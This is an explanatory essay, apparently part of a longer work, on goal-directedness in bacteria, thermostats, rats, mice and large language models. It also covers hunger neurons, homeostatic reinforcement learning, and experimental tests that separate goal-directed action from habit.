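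A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, either towards the food or away from it, and half its runs go each way. If runs towards the food last two seconds and runs away from it last one, the cell moves 40 micrometres forwards for every 20 back. Ignoring the time spent tumbling, it gets 20 micrometres closer to the food every three seconds on average.

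To compare concentrations over time, the cell needs a memory. When the receptors are empty, they activate an enzyme whose signal makes the filaments reverse. When an attractant binds to the receptors, the enzyme becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. Other enzymes then gradually add chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which returns the activity to its usual level even if the attractant is still there. Because the tags take time to catch up with the concentration, they act as a record of the recent past. This process, called adaptation, also allows the cell to detect further increases when attractant already surrounds it.

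Adaptation is a feedback process whose set point is the usual level of activity in the cell's own signalling system. The mechanism specifies no concentration of food for the cell to reach. So if a goal were just a set point, the bacterium's goal would be something like tumbling at its normal rate, which is surely not what anyone means by saying it is looking for food.

The bacterium still does well on persistence and plasticity. It can swim towards food from many starting points, and it will follow if an experimenter moves the food. But it lacks the combination of expectation and wanting that explains the rat's lever-pressing. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't digest, and it doesn't learn to ignore them. Its growth conditions affect which receptors it makes, so its behaviour is somewhat sensitive to its needs. But it can't learn, as the rat can,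 that a different action now brings the water. If a mutation reversed the effect of the signal on the filaments, the cell would swim away from food and never correct the mistake.

Okasha thinks it is too strict to require that an animal can learn which action causes which outcome. He prefers a vaguer test, on which behaviour is goal-directed in the psychological sense if it is so flexible and complex that we can't explain it without something like beliefs and desires. The bacterium fails this test too, because the receptors and their tags explain what it does. Even animals with brains can fail it unexpectedly. Experiments show that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision when they take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, although they appear to study the route first.

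A goal can be defined as an outcome that an agent encodes and that guides its actions. The bacterium fits the "agent" part of this definition much better than the thermostat does, but the thermostat fits the "encoded outcome" part better, because its dial specifies a temperature and changing the dial changes what the device brings about.

### Whose goal is it?

The thermostat's 20-degree target seems to belong to the person who set it. If the room freezes, something has gone wrong for the people in the house but not for the thermostat. A bacterium uses the food it finds to rebuild the membrane, enzymes and filaments that let it find more food. If it stopped doing this for long enough, it would cease to exist. According to self-maintenance accounts, this dependence makes a living system's goals its own, because its continued existence sets the standard by which its actions succeed or fail.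 Unlike theories that appeal to evolved functions, these accounts don't depend on the organism's ancestry, so they could apply to a cell newly assembled in a laboratory.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, develop a version of this view in which an organised pattern of sensing and moving maintains itself. They set three minimum requirements for genuinely teleological behaviour. The agent must initiate an action in relation to a goal, adjust the action to deal with disturbances, and end it in a meaningful way, for example by registering success and moving on. *E. coli* does adjust to disturbances, at least by recovering from runs in the wrong direction. But it is always either running or tumbling, so it is hard to identify when it begins to go after food or registers that it has arrived. It may therefore have a stake in reaching food without having that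 as a goal.

Self-maintenance also seems too common to be enough for a goal. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that keeps it burning, but it doesn't have goals. A defender could plausibly reply that the flame doesn't adjust its activity when something threatens it, but then self-maintenance has to be combined with something like feedback. Agents also pursue goals that don't maintain them. A hunger striker, for example, may starve for a political cause. Her body's self-maintenance helps explain how she can have goals at all, but it doesn't explain why she has this one.

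### Is the goal in the system or in the description?

Daniel Dennett thought that we should ask when it is useful to describe something as having goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three "stances". From the physical stance, we study a system's physical properties. From the design stance, we predict what it will do from how it is designed. From the intentional stance, we explain what it does by its beliefs and desires. The design stance is enough for a thermostat. Saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 16 adds nothing to the prediction that the heating will come on. Describing the rat as having beliefs and desires is more useful because this predicts what it will do when it is no longer thirsty or the lever stops working.

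Okasha reads Dennett as denying a sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and merely behaving as if one had them. Okasha thinks this may well be true, but that some attributions are still better than others. Describing the *Portia* spider as a planner, for instance, would distract from how it finds its way.

Abel and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent always depends on a "reference frame" that the observer chooses. They say an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt what it does in light of them, and they argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a choice. The physicist Niels Bohr, for example, pointed out that when someone uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or of the surroundings. Similarly, we could say that a thermostat adapts, since its output changes with the temperature,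 or that it doesn't, since it always follows the same rule.

Abel and colleagues' argument about goals draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. If the reward is zero for every action in every situation, every policy earns a total of zero, so all policies are optimal. A rat that presses the lever, a rat that sleeps all day and a rock that rolls down a hill all maximise this reward. No behaviour could therefore refute the hypothesis that the true reward is zero. To rule it out, the observer needs another principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, and they consider the choice of principle arbitrary.

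Behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal, but "arbitrary" seems too strong. The zero reward fits every behaviour because it doesn't predict any particular one, and scientists have good reasons to prefer hypotheses that could have turned out wrong. Something can also depend on a frame and still be objective. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the ground or to another train, but once we have chosen, there is a fact about how fast it is going.

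Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their main arguments is that we can always specify a goal in more detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They don't think looking inside the system solves the problem, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. In one test, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, since the networks only sorted data points, and a different method might have found the difference.

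The argument about detail is stronger, but experiments can still settle many of the important differences between descriptions. Offering *E. coli* an attractant it can't digest shows that its swimming tracks certain molecules whether or not they nourish it. That result depends on the bacterium, even though the experimenter chose what to test. But no finite number of experiments could rule out every more detailed description of an organism's goal.

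### Measuring how goal-directed something is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random:

score = average log probability of the choices under the goal hypothesis − average log probability under random guessing

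In their example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The goal hypothesis uses the softmax rule described earlier, with β set to whatever value predicts the mouse best. The best prediction gives the mouse a 0.8 probability of going towards the cheese, and its average log probability is about −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from how it ranks the outcomes.

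This gives a good answer to the puzzle about zero reward. If every outcome is equally valuable, the goal hypothesis fits any behaviour, but it predicts random choice, so it scores 0 whatever the mouse does.

The score still depends on which variables the observer chooses. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the "outcome" is just the system's own actions, any system that follows a fixed rule can get the maximum score, because some utility function favours exactly those actions. If the observer overlooks the outcome that the system is pursuing, the score may be much too low. They therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide. The observer also has to decide what counts as a choice. If the observer treats the direction the ball rolls as a choice and its height in the bowl as the outcome, the ball also gets the maximum score.

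A mouse might also score badly because it has a poor sense of smell, even if it is trying hard to find the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual score − baseline score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − baseline score)

The baseline is what an agent would score by acting at random. If the baseline is 2 and an agent scores 8 when full use of its abilities would have earned it 10, its ratio is (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.75. For the same score of 8, the ratio would be 1 if the most the agent could have scored was 8, and 0.5 if it was 14.

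Everitt and colleagues used the ratio to test eight large language models in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using imprecise measurements that it could repeat. To estimate the model's ability, they separately asked it to work out the height of a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it could build with the size of errors it had made on that task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most did worse than they seemed capable of. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

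To use the ratio, we must already know what the candidate goal is and be able to score progress towards it. We must also estimate the agent's abilities from simpler tasks. If a model doesn't try its hardest there either, we will underestimate its ability and the ratio will be too high. A low ratio doesn't show that an agent lacks goals, because the agent may be pursuing a different one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the goal given in the prompt, and that developers may have trained the models to finish tasks quickly as well.

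A working thermostat would get a ratio of 1 for keeping a room at 20 degrees, since it always makes full use of its limited ability. A thirsty rat that stopped pressing the lever to listen for a cat would get a lower ratio for obtaining water, but only because it was also trying to stay safe.

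## How does a bodily need become a motive?

A mouse that is short of food responds less directly than a thermostat does to a cold room, since the mouse may be asleep, hiding, or in a cage with no food. The psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory is the classic account of how the shortage leads to action. It holds that a departure from one of the body's set points creates a drive, which leads the animal to act, and that whatever reduces the drive is rewarding, so the animal learns to do it again.

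Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes three of its main faults. Animals eat and drink before they have any detectable deficit, and they shiver at a signal that cold is coming. People work for money, which doesn't reduce any bodily drive. Food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, although it reduces the deficit as much as eating does.

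A deficit also can't explain when an animal acts. It grows over hours, but a hungry mouse can set off for food within seconds of a door opening, though its body is no shorter of food than it was just before.

### Need, accumulation and a threshold

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, propose that the brain calculates a need from the present deficit and a prediction:

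need = present deficit + predicted change in the deficit

When a mouse expects to eat soon, the predicted change is negative and its need falls, even though its stomach is still empty. If someone then shuts the door, the prediction gets worse and the need rises.

This creates a problem if need controls action directly. A mouse that sets off for food has better prospects, so its need falls, perhaps below the level required to keep it moving. It stops, its prospects get worse, and its need rises again. In Kim and colleagues' computer simulations, an agent that acted directly on its need took longer to get food. They therefore added a second quantity, motivation, which starts to build up when food becomes accessible:

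motivation = the running total of (weight × need − leak)

The weight covers everything else that affects how quickly motivation builds, and the leak is the constant rate at which it fades. The animal acts when its motivation passes a threshold. Kim and colleagues adapted this idea from models of decision-making in which evidence accumulates until there is enough to act.

Suppose the weight is 0.5, the leak is 0.5 per second and the threshold is 6. If the need is 4, motivation grows by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 per second, so the mouse acts after 4 seconds. If the need is 2, motivation grows by 0.5 per second and the mouse acts after 12 seconds. Halving the need triples the delay because the leak stays the same. If the need is 1, the leak cancels the need's contribution, so the mouse never acts even though it still has a need.

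The running total also keeps the mouse going once it has started. If its need dropped to zero when its motivation was 9, the motivation would take 6 seconds to leak back down to the threshold. So the mouse could finish its approach even after the prospect of food had reduced its need.

### Recordings from hungry mice

Kim and colleagues looked for these two quantities in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate the body. One candidate was AgRP neurons, named after the agouti-related peptide they release. Fasting activates these neurons, and stimulating them makes mice that have eaten their fill eat voraciously. The other was a group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus with receptors for the hormone leptin. Stimulating these also increases eating.

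The researchers used a virus to make the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the light through an optical fibre. They reduced the mice to 80 to 90 per cent of their normal weight and taught them where to find a chocolate-flavoured snack. They then recorded what happened at four kinds of event, with the number of mice in brackets:

| Event | AgRP neurons | Leptin-receptor neurons |
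|---|---|---|
| The mouse leaves its shelter to seek food | Fell (4) | Rose (4) |
| The mouse touches the food | Fell (4) | Rose (4) |
| The experimenter forces the mouse into its shelter and shuts the door | Rose (5) | Stayed level (4) |
| The mouse gives up on a food tray that is too high to reach | Rose (4) | Fell (5) |

The AgRP neurons behaved as the model predicts for need. Their activity fell before the mouse ate the food it was seeking, so it can't have reflected only how much food was in the mouse's body. The leptin-receptor neurons behaved more like motivation, which should build as the mouse approaches food and disappear when it gives up.

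Kim and colleagues then fitted both models to the recordings and compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for its errors and for each adjustable parameter. The need model scored better for the AgRP neurons, and the motivation model scored better for the leptin-receptor neurons. But need and motivation often move in opposite directions, so the leptin-receptor neurons might have been signalling need in reverse, with their activity falling as need rose. In the simpler tests, an inverted need model explained their activity about as well as the motivation model did.

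To separate the two, the researchers recorded a sequence in which a door opened, the mouse went to the food and ate it, and the door closed. The closing door should raise need, and so lower inverted need, but it should not change motivation, which has already gone by the end of the meal. The researchers fitted the models to all but one of the trials and tested them on the one left out. Need was the best model for the AgRP neurons in six mice, and motivation was the best for the leptin-receptor neurons in four mice. This is better evidence than the simple tests gave, but it only shows which of four models fits best. The researchers also improved the fit by letting the end of the meal fall up to 8 seconds later than observed, to allow for food still in the mouse's mouth.

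Next, the researchers stimulated either AgRP neurons or leptin-receptor neurons for 10 seconds in well-fed mice that were heading towards cheese-flavoured snacks. If the stimulation creates need, the model predicts that motivation will build up gradually and the mouse will keep eating for a while after the stimulation ends. If it creates motivation directly, the mouse should stop eating as soon as the stimulation ends. Six mice with stimulated AgRP neurons kept eating, and four with stimulated leptin-receptor neurons stopped immediately.

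The model also predicts a delay before AgRP stimulation makes a mouse eat. Kim and colleagues didn't observe a substantial delay, and suggest this may be because their mice were already close to the food. An earlier experiment, in which mice had to search a cage for a small piece of food, did find a long delay. Kim and colleagues' explanation is reasonable, but they haven't tested it.

All the mice were male. They already knew where the food was, so the results don't explain how a hungry animal begins to search. Artificial stimulation may also push neurons beyond their normal range. It's also unclear whether food was the mice's goal or they had just learned to respond to certain cues. Kim and colleagues assumed in their model that the mice knew how to get the food, but they acknowledge that the mice may have relied partly on learned associations.

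### How hunger neurons make an animal eat

Researchers already knew that AgRP neurons respond to more than the state of the body. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) gave mice an ordinary food pellet after an overnight fast. The signal from the neurons fell by 37 per cent within five minutes, and about 96 per cent of that drop came before the first bite. The researchers had expected a gradual fall during the meal. The drop occurred in each mouse's first trial, and a rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. If the researchers took the pellet away before the mouse had eaten much, the activity recovered, though far more slowly than it had fallen. The smell of hidden peanut butter produced a smaller drop that disappeared within eight minutes. These results fit the idea that the neurons' activity reflects a prediction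 of the meal's effect, and that this prediction changes if the meal doesn't happen.

The light in these experiments comes from a protein that responds to calcium inside the neurons, so it measures firing only indirectly, but electrical recordings also show a large drop in firing. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* describes an AgRP neuron whose firing fell sharply when a hungry mouse began to drink liquid food. This is puzzling because these neurons can make a mouse eat voraciously, yet they are fairly quiet while it eats.

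One explanation is that the activity of these neurons is unpleasant and that animals learn to do what relieves it. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), mice avoided having their AgRP neurons activated, and came to prefer flavours and places that the researchers had paired with silencing them. Mice also learned to avoid the activation of neurons that promote thirst. The relief from hunger comes when a mouse finds food, before it eats. Chen and colleagues suggest that this relief could still lead to eating, because a mouse that finds food but doesn't eat it will feel hungry again, and so could learn over time to eat the food it finds.

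This explanation keeps much of Hull's theory, but the reward is now the relief that begins at the sight of food, long before the food can repair any deficit. It also gives AgRP neurons a role in learning, which has some independent support. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* reports that mice that had lost most of these neurons soon after birth were worse at finding food in two tests that required them to remember where it was. They performed normally in a water maze and in a test of learned fear, so they didn't have a general problem with learning.

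On a rival view, AgRP neurons drive eating directly, by making food more attractive. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated the neurons before giving mice any food. The mice came to prefer flavours that followed the stimulation, and a single pairing was enough to make them overeat a particular food later. Relief doesn't easily explain this, because the stimulation had already stopped when the food arrived, so some positive effect seems to outlast the firing. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019) attributes this effect to neuropeptide Y, another chemical that AgRP neurons release.

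The two views may describe different situations. *Obesity*, a review of the biology of weight gain, suggests that AgRP activity may be unpleasant when there is no food and rewarding when there is. A state could also be unpleasant and still make food more attractive. In Kim and colleagues' stimulation experiment, the mice may have kept eating because neuropeptide Y was still acting on other neurons, which need not involve a running total of need. But neuropeptide Y could also be how the brain keeps such a total, and the mice's behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

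The accumulation model also doesn't easily account for mice preferring peanut butter to ordinary food. Chen and colleagues found that peanut butter reduced AgRP activity in hungry mice by 54 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for ordinary food. If AgRP activity is the need that builds up into motivation, motivation should build more slowly for peanut butter. Kim and colleagues could give tasty foods a larger weight in the equation. That would produce the preference, but it would not explain why taste increases the weight.

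### Reward as a return towards the set points

Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Kim and colleagues drew on for their account of need, addresses a different part of the problem. It aims to explain how a need teaches an animal which actions are worth taking. The theory treats each variable that the body regulates as one dimension of a space, with the set points together marking a single ideal position. The drive is the animal's distance from that position. In a simple version with two needs:

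distance = √(hunger² + thirst²)

reward = distance before − distance after

If hunger is 3 and thirst is 4, the distance is 5. One unit of food reduces hunger to 2 and the distance to about 4.47, so the reward is about 0.53. One unit of water instead reduces thirst to 3 and the distance to about 4.24, so the reward is about 0.76. A learning rule like the one for the rat's lever then uses the reward to increase the value of the actions that led to the food or water.

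The same food can be more or less rewarding depending on the animal's state. If the animal weren't thirsty, one unit of food would reduce the distance from 3 to 2 and give a full reward of 1, so thirst makes food less rewarding. Three units of food would reduce its hunger from 3 to 0. A fourth would overshoot and increase the distance from 4 to 4.12, for a reward of −0.12. Keramati and Gutkin point out that this prediction distinguishes their theory from simpler ones in which reward keeps growing with portion size.

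They also prove that an animal that maximizes this reward will keep its deviations from the set points as small as possible, provided that it discounts future rewards, giving them less weight the later they come. For example, one animal might go straight from a distance of 5 from its set points to 0, while another first goes out to 9 and then to 0. The first gets a reward of 5, and the second gets −4 and then 9, which also adds up to 5. Without discounting, the two routes are equally good, even if a distance of 9 would nearly kill the animal. If rewards one step later count for nine-tenths as much, the second route is worth −4 + 8.1 = 4.1, so the direct route is better.

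Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount the future at all. But the result depends on defining reward as a *change* in distance. If an animal received a penalty at every step equal to its distance, it would prefer the direct route even without discounting.

The theory deals well with Hull's problem about anticipation. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up at the cue kept it closer to its set point over the following hours. The theory also predicts that an animal could learn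 a voluntary response of this kind, such as pressing a lever for heat when a cue signals that cold is coming.

A learning rule can also explain money and other learned rewards, by passing value back from food to whatever predicts food. For injected food, Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste, smell and other sensations to estimate how much a substance will reduce the deficit, and learns from that estimate. An older experiment supports this. Thirsty animals could peck a key for water, which one group received in the mouth and another received in the same amount straight to the stomach. Only the first group learned to peck. But in a related test, in which some water went to the mouth and some to the stomach, the animals stopped seeking water once they had received a certain total, whichever way it had arrived. So animals seem to learn what to do from the taste of water, while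 the water itself ends their thirst.

Estimates can also be wrong. Animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that its taste makes the brain overestimate what it will do for the body. To explain overeating, they add a bonus to the reward for very tasty food. With a bonus of 0.2, the fourth unit of food in the example would earn 0.08 instead of −0.12, so the animal would eat it. In their simulations, agents with access to such food ate more and settled above their set point. This seems realistic, but with the bonus, part of the reward no longer comes from meeting a need.

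### What the set points leave out

Some researchers doubt that the body has set points for all the variables it seems to regulate. An animal's weight, for instance, might be stable at a "settling point", where the processes that raise and lower it happen to balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can always redescribe such a balance mathematically as a set point with a drive towards it, which is enough for their proofs. But the same redescription works for the ball in the bowl, so it can't show that the brain encodes a level and acts to restore it.

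Curiosity is harder to fit into the theory. An animal whose needs are all met is at a distance of 0, so no change in its body could produce a reward except through something like the bonus for tasty food. It might still explore to find food for later, but it would have no reason to explore just to see what is there. *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation* gives an artificial agent a curiosity reward alongside a homeostatic drive, which in effect treats curiosity as a separate source of reward.

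Defenders of the theory could instead say that animals need information and that a bored animal is below its set point for it. This would preserve the equation, but if theorists could add a dimension for anything an animal turned out to pursue, the claim that reward comes from meeting needs would no longer rule anything out. To make the claim testable, they would need separate evidence of the deficit, such as harm to animals deprived of new information or neurons that track how long an animal has gone without it. For food, starvation provides the first kind of evidence and AgRP neurons the second.

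## How can an experiment tell acting for a goal from acting out of habit?

A hungry mouse may run to its food tray to get food, or because the sight of the tray triggers running. Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out the second possibility for their mice. Watching the mice more closely wouldn't have settled it, because a goal-directed action and a habit can consist of the same movements but differ in what would make the animal stop.

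The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine developed the standard test for whether an animal is acting for a goal. It uses the criteria described earlier, that the animal knows what the action causes (belief) and wants that outcome now (desire). A rat might know that a lever brings food, and want the food, but still press only because the lever is in front of it. Dickinson's 2016 definition, quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, excludes this case by requiring the belief and desire to interact so that the action is a rational means to the goal. An experimenter can therefore change what the outcome is worth to the animal, or whether the action causes it, and see whether the animal acts differently.

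### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion in three steps. The experimenter first trains a rat to press a lever for a food such as sugar pellets. Then, usually away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by injecting it with lithium chloride to make it ill after it eats them. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and counts how often it presses.

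The test has to be run without pellets because a rat acting purely from habit could otherwise press, taste a pellet it now finds disgusting, and learn to press less. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned at different times: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that delivers nothing, so the experimenter also needs control rats that still like the pellets.

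In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received another type regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an equally strong aversion to the free food. In a later test where pressing produced no food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. This is difficult to explain on Skinner's view that a rat presses because pressing has brought food in the past, since pressing had brought food to both groups. The rats seem to have stored something about which food the lever produced.

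In 1982, Adams reported that rats with much more training kept pressing even after devaluation (recounted in *Motivational control of habits*, Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025). Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After some initial training, the mice spent either two or seven days on a schedule in which a drink became available about every 30 seconds. Before each test, they had 45 minutes to drink as much as they liked of either the flavour they had earned or the other one. Mice with two days on the schedule pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned, while those with seven days pressed about as much whichever flavour they had been drinking.

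### Making the action useless

Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion. The outcome stays as attractive as before, but the action stops being a way to get it. Psychologists measure the relation between the two with a simple difference:

ΔP = probability of the outcome with the action − probability of the outcome without it

Suppose a rat's press brings water 60 per cent of the time, and water never comes otherwise. ΔP, the difference between these two probabilities, is then 0.6. If the experimenter also gives free water 60 per cent of the time when the rat isn't pressing, ΔP falls to 0. Water still follows a press as often as it did before, so a habit that depends only on this pairing should survive, but a rat that knows what its pressing causes has no reason to continue.

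Manusky and colleagues used a harsher version, in which mice lost rewards by pressing. A drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. The mice with seven days of training pressed more than those with less training, and so received fewer drinks. Because drinks were still arriving, the mice with less training might have learned to wait during the session. The researchers therefore tested the mice again the next day without drinks, and those with more training still pressed more.

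The two tests can give different results. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, cite studies in which damage to structures in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, made rats insensitive to contingency degradation but left them sensitive to devaluation. Relying on devaluation alone is also risky, because a rat may avoid a lever it associates with food that made it ill, without using any knowledge of what pressing does. *Actions and Habits* (2018) therefore holds that a change in behaviour after devaluation meets the desire criterion, but that the belief criterion also requires the change to depend on the relation between the action and its outcome. It also proposes that the contributions of the goal-directed and habitual systems add together, so a rat that presses half as much after devaluation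 may be acting partly for the goal and partly out of habit.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that extra training produces habits by making a rat press at a steady rate, not through the amount of training itself. A rat that presses steadily no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. Some reward schedules make this relation hard to detect from the start. If a pellet becomes available at random about every 30 seconds and waits for the next press, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets about 1.9 pellets a minute, and one that presses 10 times gets about 1.8. If every tenth press earned a pellet instead, the faster rat would get two and the slower rat one. Dickinson found that even brief training could produce habits when the relation between pressing and reward was as weak as in the first schedule. If he is right, a rat might keep pressing for devalued food because it has lost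 track of how pressing affects reward.

### Finding out what an outcome is now worth

An animal may also need to experience an outcome in its new state before its actions change. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. For example, the thirsty rats described earlier turned to the sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

The same seems to happen with illness. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received lithium chloride, which made them ill. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again after the illness. The illness had made them ready to find the solution disgusting, but they had to taste it to discover this. In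 experiments that pair the food with illness several times, the rats make this discovery when they eat the food again.

Robert Rescorla found evidence against this requirement. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill after they ate one of the foods. The rats did less of the action that had earned that food, although they hadn't tasted it since. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how close the action is to the food. In their own earlier experiments, rats had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the solution. They pushed the panel less even without tasting the solution again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last step before the rat went to the food.

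To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride right after the session. The other eight received it six hours later, when it had little effect on how much they valued the solution. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first just as much. In another experiment, letting rats taste the solution again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that cues associated with the solution influence actions close to it, while the value the rat has learned from experience controls earlier actions.

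This makes the devaluation test harder to interpret. An action may decline immediately because the rat is responding to nearby cues, and a goal-directed action may not decline if the rat hasn't yet found out that it no longer likes the outcome.

### Two parts of the striatum

The striatum is a large structure deep in the brain that receives signals from much of the cortex. In 2004 and 2005, Henry Yin and colleagues found that two of its parts affect behaviour in these tests differently. *Distinct cortico-striatal compartments drive competition between adaptive and automatized behavior* (Barnett, Kuznetsov and Lapish, 2023) summarises the results. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part, made rats more sensitive to devaluation. Inactivating the dorsomedial striatum, the upper inner part, made them less sensitive. Because these effects were opposite, a general decline in the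 rats' ability to do the task can't explain either one.

How much each part matters seems to change with training. In studies of animals that work for drugs, inactivating the dorsomedial part disrupts drug seeking early in training, while inactivating the dorsolateral part disrupts it after extensive training.

Manusky and colleagues used a virus to make neurons in the dorsolateral striatum sensitive to a drug that inhibits them. When they inhibited these neurons in mice with seven days of lever training, the mice became sensitive to devaluation and to the disadvantage of pressing. This suggests that the mice could still learn and use the relation between pressing and the drink, but that a habit normally prevented this knowledge from controlling their behaviour. The result counts against the idea that well-trained animals always fail the tests because they have lost this knowledge.

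### Model-based and model-free control

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a computational account of the two kinds of behaviour. A *model-based* controller stores what each action leads to and uses this to work out the action's value when choosing. A *model-free* controller stores the value of each action, learned from past rewards, but not which outcome the action produces.

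Suppose a hungry rat chooses between two doors. Each door leads either to a room where a lever releases pellets, worth 1, or to a room where a lever releases sugar solution, worth 0.5. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless by pairing them with illness in the rat's home cage, and the rat tastes them enough to find this out.

| Door | Chance of pellet room | Chance of solution room | Value before | Value after |
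|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

After enough training, both controllers value the left door at 0.9 and the right door at 0.6, so the rat goes left whichever one controls its choice. When the pellets become worthless, the model-based controller recalculates and chooses the right door on the first attempt. The model-free controller still has the old values, so it chooses the left door, and it can correct that door's value only by trying it again. With a learning rate of 0.2, two unrewarded visits lower the left door's value from 0.9 to 0.72 and then to 0.576, just below the right door's 0.6. So a model-free rat would also change its choice if the unrewarded test lasted long enough, but it would do so just as quickly if the pellets were still good.

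Model-based control is more flexible but requires more calculation. Two options at each of ten steps make 1,024 possible sequences to consider. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on whichever controller's value estimates are less uncertain. A model makes better use of limited experience, so model-based control tends to dominate early on, but the stored values become reliable with long training. This would explain why Adams's well-trained rats kept pressing.

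According to Eder and colleagues, neuroscientists commonly match model-based control to goal-directed action and the dorsomedial striatum, and model-free control to habit and the dorsolateral striatum. But a model-free controller can pass a devaluation test if the values it stores depend on hunger. A rat that has used the doors both when hungry and when full could have stored different values for the doors in each state, and would then stop going left when full without considering the pellets. Devaluation by illness avoids this problem if the rat has not chosen between the doors since becoming ill.

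Balleine and colleagues' two-action experiment is also hard to fit into the theory. Rats should do less of both actions if their model-based controller registers that the solution has become bad, and as much of both as before if it doesn't. The rats did less of only the second action. Defenders of the theory could add a separate process for cues close to the reward, but then the two controllers would no longer be enough to explain the behaviour.

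Habits may not depend on stored values. In Barnett and colleagues' computer model, prediction errors, the usual training signal for a model-free controller, train the dorsomedial striatum. The dorsolateral striatum instead learns from salience, meaning how closely the situation is connected with recent reward, and gradually links the situation to a response. These links are the model's habits, and in simulations they resisted change after devaluation and even after punishment. A model-free controller would eventually lower the value of an action that led to punishment, but a short devaluation test could give the same result for either mechanism.

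### The search for habits in people

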